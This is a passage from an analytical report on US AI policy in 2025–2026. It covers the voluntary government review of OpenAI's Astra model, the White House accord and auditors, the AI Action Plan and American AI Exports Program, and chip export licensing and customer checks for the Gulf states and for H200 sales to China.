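By September 2026 OpenAI was letting the government examine its Astra model before release. Altman called the administration's voluntary review a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyberattack capabilities. The company says models at this level need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

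This review was closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than anything OpenAI had offered in 2025. The government could examine the model and talk to the company, but because the review was voluntary, OpenAI could release Astra without a favorable result.

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that in December the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has an AI division.

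An auditor checks whether a company has met a standard and reports the result, while a licensing agency decides whether the company may act at all. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped half of its planned safety tests, the auditor can report this, and the company's directors, customers or regulators may respond. A licensing agency could keep the model off the market until the developer had finished the tests.

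The value of an audit also depends on the standard it uses. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If they mainly cover procedures, a company could pass by following its own procedures and still release a dangerous model. An auditor may also hesitate to criticize the client who pays it. But an outside auditor can examine a company continuously instead of waiting for the next release. Altman had also asked for independent audits in 2023, but in addition to a license, not instead of one.

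Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a draft AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required organizations that evaluate models to have a license. It would have allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws.

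The court test would have reversed the burden that a license imposes. A developer that needs a license has to wait until officials are satisfied, but the draft would have let it go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. This would have protected companies from officials who wanted to delay a product for political reasons or out of excessive caution. The test would also have favored release in uncertain cases, at a time when the developer usually knows far more about the model than the government does.

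The word "imminent" could have mattered a great deal. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon over the following year, a judge could agree that the result would be catastrophic but still find that it was not imminent. A later order would also do little good if the developer had already published the weights, since nobody can recall all the copies.

Few organizations can test the most advanced models, so requiring evaluators to have a license could leave too few available if approval were slow. But without licensing, a developer might choose an undemanding evaluator, unless the law required competence and independence in some other way.

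Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording. The company had not asked for an override of state laws in March 2025, and that June Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But he accepted that a federal transparency standard could later replace state rules, so the draft went further than his earlier position without plainly contradicting it. Anthropic's reply did not address the court test or the unlicensed evaluators.

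## The AI Action Plan and the American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. The administration wanted American companies to sell AI to as many friendly countries as possible, and it wanted better enforcement of the controls meant to keep advanced chips from adversaries. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program to help companies sell AI abroad.

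### What the Plan recommended on exports

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed selling the whole American AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sent buyers to America's rivals, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had made much the same argument against the Diffusion Rule. Tom’s Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States* compared the export goal to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also wanted American technology to become the world's standard.

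The alliance replaced the rule's country tiers, but the White House did not list its members or explain how a country would join. Poland, which the rule had put in Tier 2, could presumably join easily. It is less clear whether a country that buys chips from both Nvidia and Huawei could join.

To arrange the sales, Commerce would collect proposals from groups of companies and select some of them. The State Department and federal finance agencies would then help "facilitate deals that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards," according to a passage quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the order by the think tank IAPS. Microsoft had wanted security standards for foreign data centers with advanced American chips generally, but here the White House attached them to deals that the government helped arrange. A company that found its own buyer in Warsaw would have to follow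 only the usual export rules.

### What the Plan kept of control

The White House asked officials to explore location verification, which means checking that a chip is still in a country where it is allowed to be. One method, which BIS had mentioned in the Diffusion Rule, is to time a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

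A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also cause one. The chip also needs a secret key that a smuggler cannot copy to another machine. The method does not address remote access. The Plan only called for exploring the idea, while some members of Congress wanted to require it.

The White House also wanted Commerce to work with intelligence agencies to find out where chips were being diverted, and to carry out more end-use checks there. In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. The White House was particularly concerned about high-risk countries where BIS had no officer.

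The AI Action Plan's most specific proposal for closing gaps in export controls was to add controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restricted the main machines but left many of the subsystems unrestricted, so a Chinese company could import the parts and try to build a machine itself. The White House also wanted allies to adopt matching controls, and suggested tariffs as one way to press countries whose companies filled orders that American companies had to refuse.

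The Plan does not mention identity checks for cloud customers. The White House neither endorsed the cloud proposal that Commerce had left unfinished since 2024 nor told Commerce to withdraw it. It also did not propose reports on customers' training runs or a license for AI developers.

The Plan did call for customer checks in biology, where it would require research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. The White House also wanted suppliers to share information that would help them spot malicious customers. So the administration accepted that a supplier should sometimes check who is buying a dangerous product, but it did not extend the idea to rented computing.

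### How the Plan compared with the companies' requests

The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on the Plan. The table compares the Plan with what the largest companies requested in February and March 2025.

| Request | Who made it | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| End the caps on chips for friendly countries | Microsoft, OpenAI | No caps, and exports to any country that joins the alliance |
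| Keep the tiers and caps | Anthropic | Neither |
| Set security conditions for foreign data centers | Microsoft, OpenAI | Security requirements for deals that the government helps to arrange |
| Use hardware mechanisms to prevent diversion | OpenAI | A proposal to explore location verification |
| Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | No mention of the H20 |
| Give BIS more resources | Microsoft, Google, Anthropic | More monitoring, but no budget figure |
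| Leave published model weights unrestricted | Meta | Encouragement for open models |
| Test powerful models for security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI on a voluntary basis | Government evaluations in partnership with developers |
| Override state AI laws | Google, OpenAI | Attention to state AI laws when awarding federal money, but no override |

OpenAI and Microsoft got what they wanted on caps, though BIS had already granted it in May. Anthropic got more of what it wanted on testing than on exports. The White House assigned the evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic had asked it to preserve, but did not require developers to take part.

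A match between a company's request and the Plan is weak evidence that the company influenced the Plan, since several companies often wanted the same thing and the administration had its own reasons for wanting it.

### Reactions from Nvidia and Anthropic

Huang appeared at the Washington event where Trump presented the Plan, and told the audience that America's unique advantage was Trump himself.

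Anthropic praised much of the AI Action Plan, including the sections on data centers and testing, but had a serious reservation about chip sales to China. The week before, Nvidia had announced that the government would let it sell its H20 chip there again, reversing the April restriction. Anthropic agreed with the White House that denying computing to adversaries was a matter of national security, and argued that selling the H20 to China contradicted that position.

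Anthropic argued that selling the H20 would give Chinese developers more memory bandwidth than any Chinese-made chip offered. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. A newer AI model may work through a problem at length before answering, and how fast it does so depends heavily on that rate. Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but Anthropic wrote that the company was struggling to make enough chips of any kind.

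Anthropic also predicted that American sales would not persuade Beijing to give up its goal of self-reliance. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales were very small, which fits that prediction better than Huang's hope of keeping Chinese developers building on Nvidia's chips. The small sales don't show what would have happened if Washington had never restricted the chip.

### From the order to the call for proposals

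In Executive Order 14320, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump gave Commerce 90 days to establish the American AI Exports Program. Commerce then had to invite proposals from industry consortia, groups of companies that could together supply everything a buyer needs to use AI. Each proposal had to:

- contain a full-stack package, from chips to finished applications
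- name target countries or regional blocs
- explain who would build, own and operate the data centers
- list the federal support that the group wanted
- comply with export controls, rules on investment abroad and policies on end users.

The Secretary of Commerce would consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before designating the selected proposals as priority packages. Federal agencies could then support these packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

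The Commerce Department launched the program in October 2025 but was not yet ready to take proposals. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes plans for a government export team and a website to connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers." Commerce also asked the public how the program should work.

*American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), called the effort a "strong opportunity" for the United States to cement its lead. FDD is a think tank that favors a hard line on China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was also supportive, but advised Commerce to spend public money only on strategically important exports that private companies would not have delivered anyway, and to do so with effective national security standards. Industry associations also responded, including SEMI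 (2025), which represents companies that supply chip factories, and CCIA, which in 2024 had opposed identity checks for cloud customers.

Commerce opened the first call for proposals on April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order. Companies had until June 30 to apply.

### What a consortium had to offer

The first call was for "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a package to many possible buyers. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes exports, set out the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). BIS, which controls exports, is also part of Commerce.

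A package needed five layers, and the ownership rules differed between them.

| Layer | Examples | Main ownership or content rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | At least 51 percent US content by value, for a presumption in the proposal's favor |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Model owner at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled, with an exception for open models |
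| Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms or government offices | No supplier from a country of concern |

"Country of concern" is a legal category that includes China. The company that provided the largest share of each layer by value had to belong to the consortium. An American company with experience abroad had to lead the consortium as its "anchor member," submit the proposal and deal with the government.

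The hardware rule measures US content by the value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, so an American brand is not enough. If a package contains $1 billion of hardware, including $700 million of chips made in Taiwan, its US content is at most 30 percent. Commerce would not automatically reject such a package, but the consortium would lose the presumption and need a national interest exception.

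The exception for open models lets an American company build a package around a foreign model if the company handles work such as deployment, security and support. The exception does not cover Chinese models. In exceptional cases, Commerce could let a foreign "national champion" provide the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

Commerce was more flexible about security than BIS had been in the Diffusion Rule. A consortium had to describe its protections and the American cybersecurity standards they met, but it could use comparable standards suited to the target market. This avoided the problem Oracle's Ken Glueck had raised about applying the US government's own cloud standard to sites abroad, and it gave the officials reviewing each proposal more discretion.

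A proposal had to identify items, destinations and uses that might raise export control issues, and describe how the consortium would comply. It did not have to name a buyer, and Commerce accepted preliminary information from applicants that did not yet know their end users.

Selected packages would go on a "menu" for American officials to show foreign governments and companies. These packages could also get faster handling of related license applications and priority referrals to federal lenders. Commerce did not guarantee a license, a loan or a sale.

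If BIS has no more licensing officers than before, reviewing applications from the program first will make companies outside it wait longer.

### Results by December 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the number officials had expected, IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported. Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the growing work of promoting American business abroad.

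Commerce had intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete. Even a proposal submitted on the last day would have received a decision by about the third week of September, unless officials had to ask for more information. Commerce announced its first selections on November 16. By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence", and the program had become the American SI Exports Program.

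Commerce selected 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, some leading more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Commerce had set no limit on the number of packages, so it may still select some of the other 45.

The number of packages is a poor guide to the number of chips that will go abroad. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package from Salesforce, a business software company, that combines AI agents with data management tools and models from Salesforce and other companies. All of it runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure. A foreign ministry of health could buy these services without receiving any chips.

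The first destinations were announced a week later. *'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) reported White House plans for the program to supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia, plus a $1 billion data center in Brunei. No consortium appears to have completed an export under a selected package by early December, and no federal agency appears to have announced a loan or guarantee for one. Commerce had named the packages less than three weeks earlier, so it is too soon to call this a failure.

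On the same day, Commerce announced a much larger plan for chip exports, agreeing to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two-thirds would go to data centers that American companies operate there, and the rest to Qatar's national AI company. Commerce presented this as an agreement between governments and did not connect it to the exports program. The 300,000 figure is a limit on authorizations and does not measure how many chips have arrived.

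Commerce was due to open a second route, for "on-demand" consortia, on November 30. These consortia form around a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This route may produce exports sooner because these groups already have a buyer in mind.

### Whether the program adds to exports

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that America's continued leadership in AI depended on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world." Supporters can point out that a foreign government may want one supplier to take responsibility for the whole system, and may trust an offer more if American diplomats support it. Federal loans could also help buyers who cannot pay for a data center in advance.

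Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They wanted it to use the program as a foreign policy tool instead. Their concern resembles CNAS's advice about public money. For example, if a bank in Manila already planned to rent servers from Microsoft, including Microsoft's package in the program would not increase American exports, even if officials later counted the contract as a success.

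Commerce had partly accepted this reasoning in its call for proposals. It preferred markets where American help could change a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But it could select packages for any other market, and consortia did not have to show that a deal would fail without federal support.

The criticism is stronger for packages that include new data centers, because during a chip shortage a promotion campaign may change where chips go without increasing total sales. Redirecting chips could still serve the administration's purpose if the alternative is a Huawei data center in Malaysia, but it could also leave fewer chips for data centers in Texas.

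### Customer checks when the government helps to sell

The Diffusion Rule and the 2024 cloud proposal would have made sellers check customers for reasons to refuse them. Under the exports program, American officials may find the customer, recommend the seller and help arrange the loan, which changes who checks the customer and when.

The Commerce Department evaluates the consortium first, often before anyone knows who will buy the package. At that stage, it examines the owners of the American companies and their suppliers. Once there is a buyer, BIS can review the sale if it requires an export license. On its page for applicants, *AI Consortia*, the department repeats that its officials will help arrange deals with "trusted foreign buyers," but it does not explain there how a buyer earns that trust.

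The call for proposals also does not separately require a consortium to identify who will later rent computing from an exported data center. A seller could know that a Philippine telephone company was buying the servers without knowing that a Chinese developer planned to rent half of them. Commerce can address this in the terms of an individual approval. The Qatar agreement, for example, includes know-your-customer (KYC) requirements, which BIS will monitor.

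Government involvement could improve the check. Intelligence agencies may know things about a buyer's owners that no company could find in public records. Federal lenders apply their own standards before lending. And a government that helps with price and financing can demand security terms that a seller would hesitate to raise alone, for fear of losing the contract to a competitor.

The program could also weaken sellers' checks on buyers. Suppose an American embassy introduces a data center company to a consortium, and a sales manager then notices that the company has unclear ownership and no experience with AI chips. Under BIS guidance, both are reasons to ask more questions, and the seller is still responsible for complying with export law. But the manager may assume that the embassy has already asked. If the chips later turn up in China, the seller can argue that it relied on the government's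 introduction, and prosecutors may find it harder to prove that the seller knew of the risk.

Commerce also has a conflict of interest. The Secretary decides that a package is in the national interest, and then BIS, which reports to the Secretary, decides whether to license a sale from it. Officials may be reluctant to refuse a deal that their department has been promoting. The other departments involved in licensing can object, which gives some protection, but they also helped choose the packages.

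Malaysia became an early test in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) named it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and required a license for advanced chips going there. Within days the White House was promoting an American AI cloud for the same country. The two policies are compatible if an American company owns the chips, because BIS exempted companies from the new country requirement if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and they meet reporting duties. A Malaysian company without an American parent would need a license to own the chips itself, even if American officials had introduced it to the seller.

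## Customer checks in individual export approvals

After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a data center company in Poland or India could buy advanced American chips without a license or a promise to check its own customers. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China still needed licenses, and they wanted very large numbers of chips. The administration negotiated conditions, including customer checks, country by country and sometimes company by company.

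### The Gulf agreements

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it. The department said the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers." The two governments would work on stronger know-your-customer (KYC) protocols to control who used the computing.

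The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, a fifth of them for G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The Emirates would match the value of the chips with investment in the United States. Most of the buildings for the chips did not exist yet. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) put the campus's planned capacity for 2026 at 200 megawatts. That would run about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling.

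The US government relied mainly on American operators to keep the chips from the wrong users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data center and the same company or another approved American one provided the cloud service. An American operator has more to lose from breaking US law than a foreign one, but it still has to find out who is behind each account, because a Chinese developer could, for instance, open one through a subsidiary in Dubai.

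The licenses followed slowly. Microsoft received its first from the new administration in September 2025, for GB300 chips equivalent in computing power to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. If Microsoft was comparing 16-bit speeds, the license covered about 7,500 GB300s. In October, BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies operating in the Emirates, including Oracle, but none for G42.

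G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, both got approval on November 19. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Measured by 16-bit speed, that equals about 88,000 H100s, well above the 50,000 the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country for three years and close to the 80,000 it would have allowed a single approved operator by late 2025. The Daily Star's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal* reports that Humain had plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years.

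#### What the governments disclosed

Commerce made the November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements or say whether an American company had to operate the chips that G42 and Humain bought.

A few terms became public in other ways. Humain's chief executive said he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment (Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025)). Microsoft said that a binding agreement it signed with G42 in 2024, when it invested in the company, commits both to meet or exceed US standards on export controls, physical security and KYC. Microsoft also said it had built a compliance system based on auditing standards, but its description omits the customer checks.

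In the publicly known outline of the Gulf arrangement, operators check their customers and BIS checks the operators. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what proof of identity an operator must collect, or whether it must turn away every company with a Chinese parent or only those with military ties, so it is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. NDTV reported that some US officials thought the security conditions in the May agreement with the Emirates were not detailed enough.

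The penalty for a breach is also unpublished, but under general export law, breaking a license condition is a violation. BIS can suspend or revoke the license and impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Miller & Chevalier note that Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay that maximum, about $252 million, over unlicensed shipments. The threat of losing the next license may matter more than a fine to a buyer that needs new chips every year.

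#### License-free access in July 2026

BIS gave up some of that leverage in a July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule allowed Emirati government agencies and a list of named companies to receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a license. The list had eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI), as well as G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

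The rule does not require customer identification. It requires the recipient and all end users to be on the approved list, but in export law an end user is ordinarily someone who receives the item, so a company that only rents the chips over the internet would probably not need to be listed. The catch-all controls still apply, so Microsoft could not knowingly let Chinese military intelligence train a model in Abu Dhabi. The private and government agreements may impose stricter duties, but BIS did not write them into the regulation.

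BIS kept a deadline for the Emirati companies, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that they will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then. It did not explain what becoming a US company would involve, and a change of legal address would do little to show who uses the chips.

### The terms for selling H200 chips to China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Unlike the Gulf terms, these conditions are public, and they include the most detailed customer checks the administration had written into a chip regulation up to then.

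BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, if the exporter could certify that it met a list of conditions. Several of these conditions protect American buyers. For example, the total computing power exported to China in a given chip may not exceed half of what US customers have received in that chip since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

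The conditions on customers work through the Chinese buyer:

- The buyer must have KYC procedures to keep military, intelligence and weapons users, and companies on the US Entity List, from using the chips remotely. Nvidia has to obtain a description of the procedures and give it to BIS.
- Nvidia must also give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers who are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is based there.
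- If the buyer rents out computing, Nvidia must verify that the buyer will not give prohibited users remote access to models trained on the chips. The buyer also may not pass the weights of those models to users it has not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.

Suppose the internet company Tencent buys H200s for its cloud business. A Shanghai logistics company that plans to rent some of them has to pass Tencent's screening and appear on Nvidia's list, while a Brazilian retailer only has to pass the screening. The rule does not specify how Tencent should add customers who sign up after BIS has granted the license.

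The limit on weights is harder to reconcile with the practice of many Chinese developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition could prevent a cloud company from publishing a model trained on these chips, because the company could not disclose every future user in advance. The Diffusion Rule had exempted published weights.

#### Who would verify the checks

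BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications, using any methods it considered appropriate. This is difficult in China, where American officials need the government's cooperation to inspect a data center. The rule also requires testing by an independent American laboratory, but the laboratory only measures samples of the chips before export and does not check Tencent's customers.

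The consequences of a breach are also uneven. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends the exporter's access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another. The rule sets no specific penalty for a buyer whose customer screening fails. An exporter that submits a false certification can face the usual penalties, and BIS could refuse the buyer further chips or put it on the Entity List. But if a Chinese cloud company rents access to the chips to a military laboratory and hides this, the American exporter may never find out. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder, 2026) reports that Lutnick deferred to Trump when senators asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions.

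#### Nvidia's objections

The US government told Nvidia in January that it would approve a sale of AI chips to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as drafted, among other conditions. Nvidia said it was only an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf. "Although KYC is important, KYC is not the issue," a spokesperson said. The company wanted conditions that were "commercially practical" and warned that buyers would otherwise choose foreign alternatives.

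Nvidia reasonably argued that it could describe ByteDance's screening procedures to BIS but could not carry them out. But the government wanted Nvidia's signature because Nvidia is the only party to the sale that BIS can easily punish. Lutnick told senators on February 10 that the license terms were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them.

Nvidia got its first H200 license later that month, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under US licenses understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in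 about a month at 40 percent of peak speed.

James also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. The chips may have been meant for Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, or BIS may have made exceptions. Outsiders would need to see the licenses to know.

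On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it would stop all H200 sales in China, even though American officials had approved them. Colette Kress, who was acting chief executive between Huang's resignation and his return later that month, announced the decision along with a new board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

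### The draft rule that Commerce withdrew

Between the January rule and the first H200 deliveries, the administration considered requiring licenses worldwide again. BIS sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House's regulatory review office on February 26, 2026. Reuters reported that the draft sorted foreign buyers by the size of their installations.

| Size of installation | Reported condition |
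|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to prevent linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

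Preventing customers from linking chips into clusters would have made small installations much less useful for training, while still letting a hospital or university run trained models. But it would also have required Nvidia and AMD to monitor thousands of small customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Brazilian university could have bought 500 H100s without a license, but under the draft it would have needed one unless its supplier monitored the chips.

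For the largest buyers, the draft combined security terms with investment terms. A buyer's promise to finance a data center in the United States doesn't help regulators learn who will rent the chips it installs abroad. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion to China. But he said worldwide licensing raised concerns that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. The reported terms included no penalty for a buyer that broke its promises, and Reuters found nothing in the draft about model weights.

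The public record contains little about what companies thought of the draft. Nvidia and AMD did not immediately comment to Reuters, and Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, eight days after the Reuters article. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that people who had seen the draft considered it "quite burdensome." Commerce had used nearly the same word about the Diffusion Rule and had insisted on social media that it would not return to that policy. It said it was discussing how to formalize the approach of its Gulf agreements.

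An official told Freifeld that the plan "was always a draft and remains a draft." It was legally a draft, but it was further along than that description suggests. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS had submitted it as a final rule, which an agency normally does when it is ready to publish. The withdrawal notice gave no reason, but a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration. The administration had no general replacement for the Diffusion Rule until BIS issued its rule on remote access that November.

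### Speed and predictability

An individual approval can be faster than a general rule, because officials do not have to settle a policy for the whole world first. But in the Gulf, Microsoft waited four months after the May agreement and G42 waited six, and the pace frustrated some Emirati officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025) that the company had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. Asked about G42, he doubted anyone could predict the timetable.

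Part of the delay came from the terms, which tied the timing of further licenses to the Emirates' investment plans. A company could meet every security condition and still have to wait for a deal in which it had no part. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS also processed license applications more slowly on average during this period, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

Soon after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Bean warned in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that Commerce would struggle to negotiate and enforce many separate agreements, which would still impose significant compliance costs on American companies. He added that the agreements left open the question of Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

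Large companies can sell their ability to handle this complexity. OpenAI's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that Oracle had become OpenAI's "one-stop-shop for any country," partly because Oracle dealt with chip export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). A neocloud without experienced export lawyers has less to offer a customer like OpenAI. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions would also have favored large companies, but a small company could have read them before deciding whether to apply.

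General rules were not reliably predictable either. A company that had spent money to meet the Diffusion Rule's conditions in Poland would have been worse off than one that waited. Individual approvals also have an advantage when buyers differ greatly, because officials can ask G42 about its former ties to Huawei without asking every university in Brazil the same questions. They can also release chips in batches and stop if something goes wrong.

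### Disclosure and lobbying

Export law generally keeps license applications confidential because they contain business secrets. As a result, a company cannot tell whether its competitor got easier terms. In October 2025 an official would not give the value of the chips approved for the Emirates or of the matching investment, so outsiders could not check whether the two were equal.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge accusations of favoritism. In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate the Emirati approvals. They wrote that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and G42's controlling shareholder, had bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, months before the May 2025 agreement. In August, in a request published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator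 Elizabeth Warren asked what risk analysis Commerce had done before the July rule. She cited reports that the White House had overruled the department's staff.

These letters came from political opponents, and the order of events does not prove that the administration approved the chips because of the investment. The administration had other reasons for the agreement, including the promised investment in the United States and the hope of keeping Huawei out of the region. But if the security conditions were public, outsiders could at least judge whether they were strict enough to justify the approvals.

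Pressure can also come from inside the government. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff in 2026 to approve H200 sales faster. The published H200 conditions could not prevent this pressure, but they gave staff a written standard to cite.

Companies also lobby over general rules, as Nvidia did over the Diffusion Rule. But a general rule usually gives the same benefit to every company in the same situation, so a company that lobbies for a higher cap also helps its competitors. The July 2026 rule for the Emirates is general in form, but its benefits go to companies that BIS named. Anthropic and CoreWeave were not on the original list, but either could ask to join it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide.

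## Where companies split over bills in Congress

While the administration negotiated export terms deal by deal, members of Congress tried to write some controls into law. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips that a company wanted to sell to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the use of chips over a network as it controls their export.

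None of the three had become law by December 5, 2026. Their sponsors' best chance was to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure that might never get its own vote in the Senate can become law as part of that bill, so much of the lobbying was about what it would include.

### First claim for American buyers

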